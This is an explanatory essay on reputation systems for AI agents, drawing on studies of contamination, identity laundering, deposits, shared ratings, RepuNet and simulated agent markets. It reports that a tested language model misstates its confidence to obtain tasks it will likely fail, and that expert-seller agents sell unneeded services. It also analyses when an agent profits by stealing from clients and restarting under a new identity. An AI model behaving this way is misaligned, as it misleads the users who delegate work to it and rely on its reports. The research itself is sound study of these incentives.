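Suppose an agent succeeds in 950 of its first 1,000 runs, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds 70% of the time. After 50 more runs, the agent's overall success rate is still 94%. The new model benefits from the old model's work, so the contamination is between versions instead of between partners. This can happen without bad intent, because providers often update their models without telling anyone.

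Operators can also do this deliberately. Hu and colleagues describe swapping an agent's configuration while keeping its good name, starting over after a bad record, and "fork laundering", in which someone copies a trusted agent's behaviour, modifies the copy and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

Hu and colleagues' second argument is that a bad reputation can't discipline a language model the way it disciplines a person. The model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. Whatever it learns from a bad rating lasts only as long as its context or stored memory, which the operator can erase. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents and that operators should rely on live monitoring and technical limits instead.

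That conclusion goes too far. A record can help predict an agent's behavior as long as the agent keeps behaving in a similar way, even if it doesn't care about its score. Buyers learn from a car model's reliability record in the same way. Hu and colleagues answer a similar objection about marketplace reviews by pointing out that goods don't silently change and that manufacturers are liable for defects. But their answer also suggests that agents' records would be more useful if each record were tied to a fixed configuration and somebody were accountable for the results.

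### The model, the configuration or the operator

| Record attached to | What it helps predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Weaknesses common to agents built on it | Combines well-built and badly built agents |
| Exact configuration | How this version will perform | Little evidence after each update |
| Operator | Care in building, testing and repairing agents | Combines the operator's good and bad agents |

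Keeping a single record for each base model would cause the most contamination, because one careless developer's failures would count against many unrelated products built on the same model. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it listed relied on just three model families.

For configurations, they favour a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and its components, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change must be to count. If every new memory counted, an agent that learns from its work could never build a record. One compromise would be to count the previous version's results at a reduced weight until the new version has enough of its own.

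The case for rating operators is that they persist when their agents are updated and lose income when clients leave. Hu and colleagues accept that this works where someone can identify the operator, as with today's commercial services. They expect it to work less well as chains of delegation get longer, because the person who takes the blame may have had little control over the failure. It fails completely for agents with no owner, some of which already control their own digital wallets. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run, so that there is always a responsible owner.

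An operator's record can still mislead a client who wants one particular agent. If nine of an operator's agents are 95% reliable and the tenth is 70% reliable, the operator's average is 92.5%, which overstates the weak agent's reliability by 22.5 percentage points and understates that of the others by 2.5. It makes sense to use the configuration's record for forecasts and the operator's record for penalties.

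### When future earnings deter cheating

The economic argument for reputation is that an agent with a good record has future income to lose. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either keep working honestly or steal from its clients once and start again. In the simplest version, where reputations hardly change from one period to the next, honesty pays if

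f·v / (1 − β) ≥ θ·v − κ + β·W

Here v is the business the agent handles per period, f is the share it keeps as a fee, θ is the share it could steal and κ is the cost of starting again. β is the value of a dollar next period relative to a dollar now. W is the value of the new identity, including any profit from cheating again.

In an example based on values from the simulations, an agent handles $1,000 per period, keeps 6% and could steal 70%. Starting again costs $50, and the discount factor β is 0.95. Staying honest is worth $1,200 in total.

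| Business a new identity attracts per period | Value of cheating | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $661 | Yes |
| $100 | $1,030 | Yes |
| $200 | $2,360 | No |

Cheating becomes profitable when a new identity attracts about $113, or 11% of the old one's business. If starting again were free, less than 4% would be enough. The agent can profit without rebuilding its full reputation by stealing a smaller amount under each new name.

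A good reputation can also increase the temptation to cheat, since clients entrust more money to a trusted agent. If β is 0.9, staying honest is worth $600 to the agent in the example, less than the $700 it could steal. If a new identity would attract $10, this agent would cheat, but an agent handling $100 per period would not, because the theft would hardly cover the cost of starting again.

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats can restore the incentive to be honest. With a deposit of 20% of the business, the agent in the last example nets only $500 from the theft. If tying up the deposit costs 3% of its value per period, honesty is worth $540 and cheating about $455. But honest agents pay that cost too, and in the model they respond by putting less effort into their work. Gatta and colleagues also warn that a deposit that costs more than the fee brings in could make cheating more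 attractive.

In simulations, forcing a cheating agent to start again under a new identity generally deterred cheating better than lowering its score and letting it keep the old one. An agent that kept its old identity would still attract business because of its long record.

### Undeserved blame can weaken the deterrent

Gatta and colleagues assume that blame always falls on the right agent, but their formula also suggests how contamination could lead an honest agent to cheat. In the second row of the table, honesty is worth $1,200 and cheating $1,030. If partners' failures damage the agent's record and halve its business to $500, honesty is worth $600 and cheating $680, so an agent that had been honest would now gain more by cheating.

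Contamination can also reduce the incentive to cheat. In the example with β at 0.9, an agent whose business fell from $1,000 to $400 would no longer gain from cheating, because there would be less to steal. Contamination weakens the deterrent mainly where expected fees keep the agent honest.

An honest operator may also abandon a contaminated record. With a $50 restart cost and β at 0.95, this pays if the new identity would attract at least $44 more business per period than the old one. Whitewashing is therefore not proof of misconduct. Clients' suspicion of newcomers limits how often it pays, but it also leaves an unfairly blamed agent to choose between a contaminated record and a new identity that clients distrust.

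Penalties make accurate attribution more important. If wrong verdicts cost an honest agent a $200 deposit once every ten periods, it loses $20 per period on average, a third of its $60 fee. Its operator might then leave the market even if the agent works well. It would be safer to take deposits only for violations that signed records can prove, and to let uncertain blame affect only the forecast.

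### Ratings shared on purpose

An employer may deliberately let one person's results affect another's rating to make both work harder. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) studies when this helps. In its model, human employees do separate tasks, and each one's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. The employer turns the outputs into ratings. Future employers pay each person according to the talent they infer from those ratings, so people work harder to appear talented.

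Colleagues often have similar talent because the same firm selected and trained them, so a colleague's good result suggests that the employee is talented too. But it also makes the employee's own good result look more like a product of talent than of effort. The best rating has to balance these two effects.

Yildirim calls a rating "team-based" if colleagues' good results raise it and "relative" if they lower it. When future employers see only their own candidate's rating and each employee's luck is independent, the best rating is team-based if talent varies less than luck. An employee's own output is then weak evidence of talent, and the group's results add useful information. If talent varies more than luck, the best rating is relative.

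Correlated luck favours relative ratings, because a colleague's result then helps show whether conditions were good or bad. For employees who are alike, the rating should be relative once the correlation of luck exceeds

(ρ/2)·(1 − σ²/ν²)

where ρ is the correlation of talent, σ² is the variance of talent and ν² is the variance of luck. The table applies Yildirim's formulas to two employees whose talents have a correlation of 0.6.

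| Variance of talent relative to luck | Correlation of luck | Weight on own output | Weight on colleague's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 | 0.34 | +0.03 |
| Half | 0.3 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Double | 0 | 0.67 | −0.07 |

In all three cases, rating each employee only on their own output would produce about 99% as much effort as sharing ratings. The theory therefore supports sharing ratings, but in these examples the gain is tiny, and a shared rating is harder to use as a forecast.

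Most agent registries are public, which changes the result. Yildirim finds that if everyone can see all the ratings and effort costs are similar, the employer does best by publishing every output. In the first row of the table, this produces about 9% less effort than the best confidential rating, because future employers give the colleague's output more weight.

In a pipeline, unlike in separate tasks, one agent's effort can also improve another's output. Yildirim shows that such help increases the weight a rating should give to colleagues' results. This could justify giving a Reviewer some credit for the Writer's final text. But Yildirim's model assumes a person who wants future work and adjusts their effort to get it, and for AI agents that person is more likely to be the operator than the language model.

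### RepuNet: reputations that agents can see

Language models can nevertheless respond directly to reputations held in memory. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested this with a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent describes its own reputation and its partner's in words and gives each a score from −1 to 1. It can also pass on gossip, and it decides whether to keep a link to the partner for future encounters.

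The researchers ran groups of 20 agents, some selfish and some public-spirited, in three situations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain from cooperating, but each gains more by betraying a partner who cooperates. In the second, agents decided whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme that benefits everyone. In the third, an investor entrusted money to a partner who could break their agreement on how to share the proceeds. The table shows the average rates of cooperation at the end of five runs.

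| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations produced most of the gain, and gossip added only a few points. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut their links to agents with low scores. The results don't show how much of the gain came from agents behaving better and how much came from them choosing better partners. In the energy-saving experiment, about 90% of the gossip was positive.

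These conditions favoured a reputation system. Hu and colleagues point out that the agents kept the same identities and configurations and faced no attackers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could also see what its partner had done, so it knew who was responsible. If someone else's mistake lowered an agent's score, the same habit of cutting links would isolate an innocent agent. The agents ran on the older GPT-4o mini, although Ren and colleagues also tested their system on three other models.

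### Markets give a less consistent picture

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) had language models compete in a simulated market for freelance work. Each model had a public rating for every type of task. In each round, a model could either bid for jobs or train, which earned no income but improved its skill and updated its rating.

The models differed widely in how often they trained. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% of rounds and Llama 4 Maverick in none. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, while training in only 3% of rounds, mainly because it underbid its rivals. The models trained more when their pay depended on the quality of their work than when quality affected only their future ratings. They trained less when the market revealed the previous round's winning prices, because they concentrated on undercutting each other.

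A reputation can also replace one kind of bad behaviour with another. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a market in which expert sellers know more than their customers. When the experts cared about efficiency, reputations reduced overcharging and fewer customers got less than they needed, but more got services they did not need. Repeated dealings did little to prevent dishonesty, because the language models playing the customers did not punish it.

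### How agents may respond to shared blame

The example with agents A, B and C shows what a score based only on joint success would encourage. A starts with a score of 63%.

| What A does | A's score |
|---|---|
| Improves its own reliability from 95% to 99% | 66% |
| Catches half of C's mistakes | 77% |
| Gets another 95% agent to replace C | 86% |

A gains more than eight times as much from replacing C as from improving its own work. It also gains from checking C's output. This is the best argument for some shared blame, because if A were scored only on its own step, it would have no reason to check. These predictions assume that the agent or its operator tries to raise its score.

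**Refusing hard tasks.** In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an agent that reports its confidence before a user decides whether to give it a task. The user sees a result only after delegating, so an agent that is likely to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and being rejected. The language model they tested mostly did the opposite, reporting high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and low confidence on only about 2% of those it would probably complete. It had access to its true chance of success and earned a fee for every task it received, whether or not it succeeded.

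Future reputation seemed to restrain the model somewhat. It bluffed 12–16 percentage points more often once the current fee mattered enough relative to the next one. On real mathematics questions, the game's incentives widened the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy from 10 to 19 points. An agent that earned nothing for failed tasks might refuse more tasks.

**Avoiding partners.** The broken links in RepuNet show that language models may avoid agents with low scores. People also avoid partners, even good ones, who could hurt their own ratings. Yildirim cites a 2012 report by the journalist Kurt Eichenwald that top developers at Microsoft tried not to work with other top developers because the company ranked employees against each other. If they had shared blame instead, they would have had reason to work together and avoid weak or unknown colleagues.

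Other agents may judge a newcomer with no record of its own by its group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested 18 models in small societies with arbitrary group labels. Once agents had to give something up to be generous, the label alone had little effect. Agents favoured their own group because they had seen its members favour each other, and they extended this treatment to strangers with the same label. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, the stronger models went by the individual's record. A separate record for each agent could therefore protect a good agent from its group's reputation, at least among the stronger models.

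The models that checked their teammates more after a failure in the survival game were protecting themselves from a wrong password and had no public score to defend. Motivation may not be enough to make agents check their inputs more carefully, since agents told explicitly to put the evidence first still copied earlier agents' mistakes. Shared blame gives an operator a reason to build in better checks, but the agent still has to be able to carry them out.
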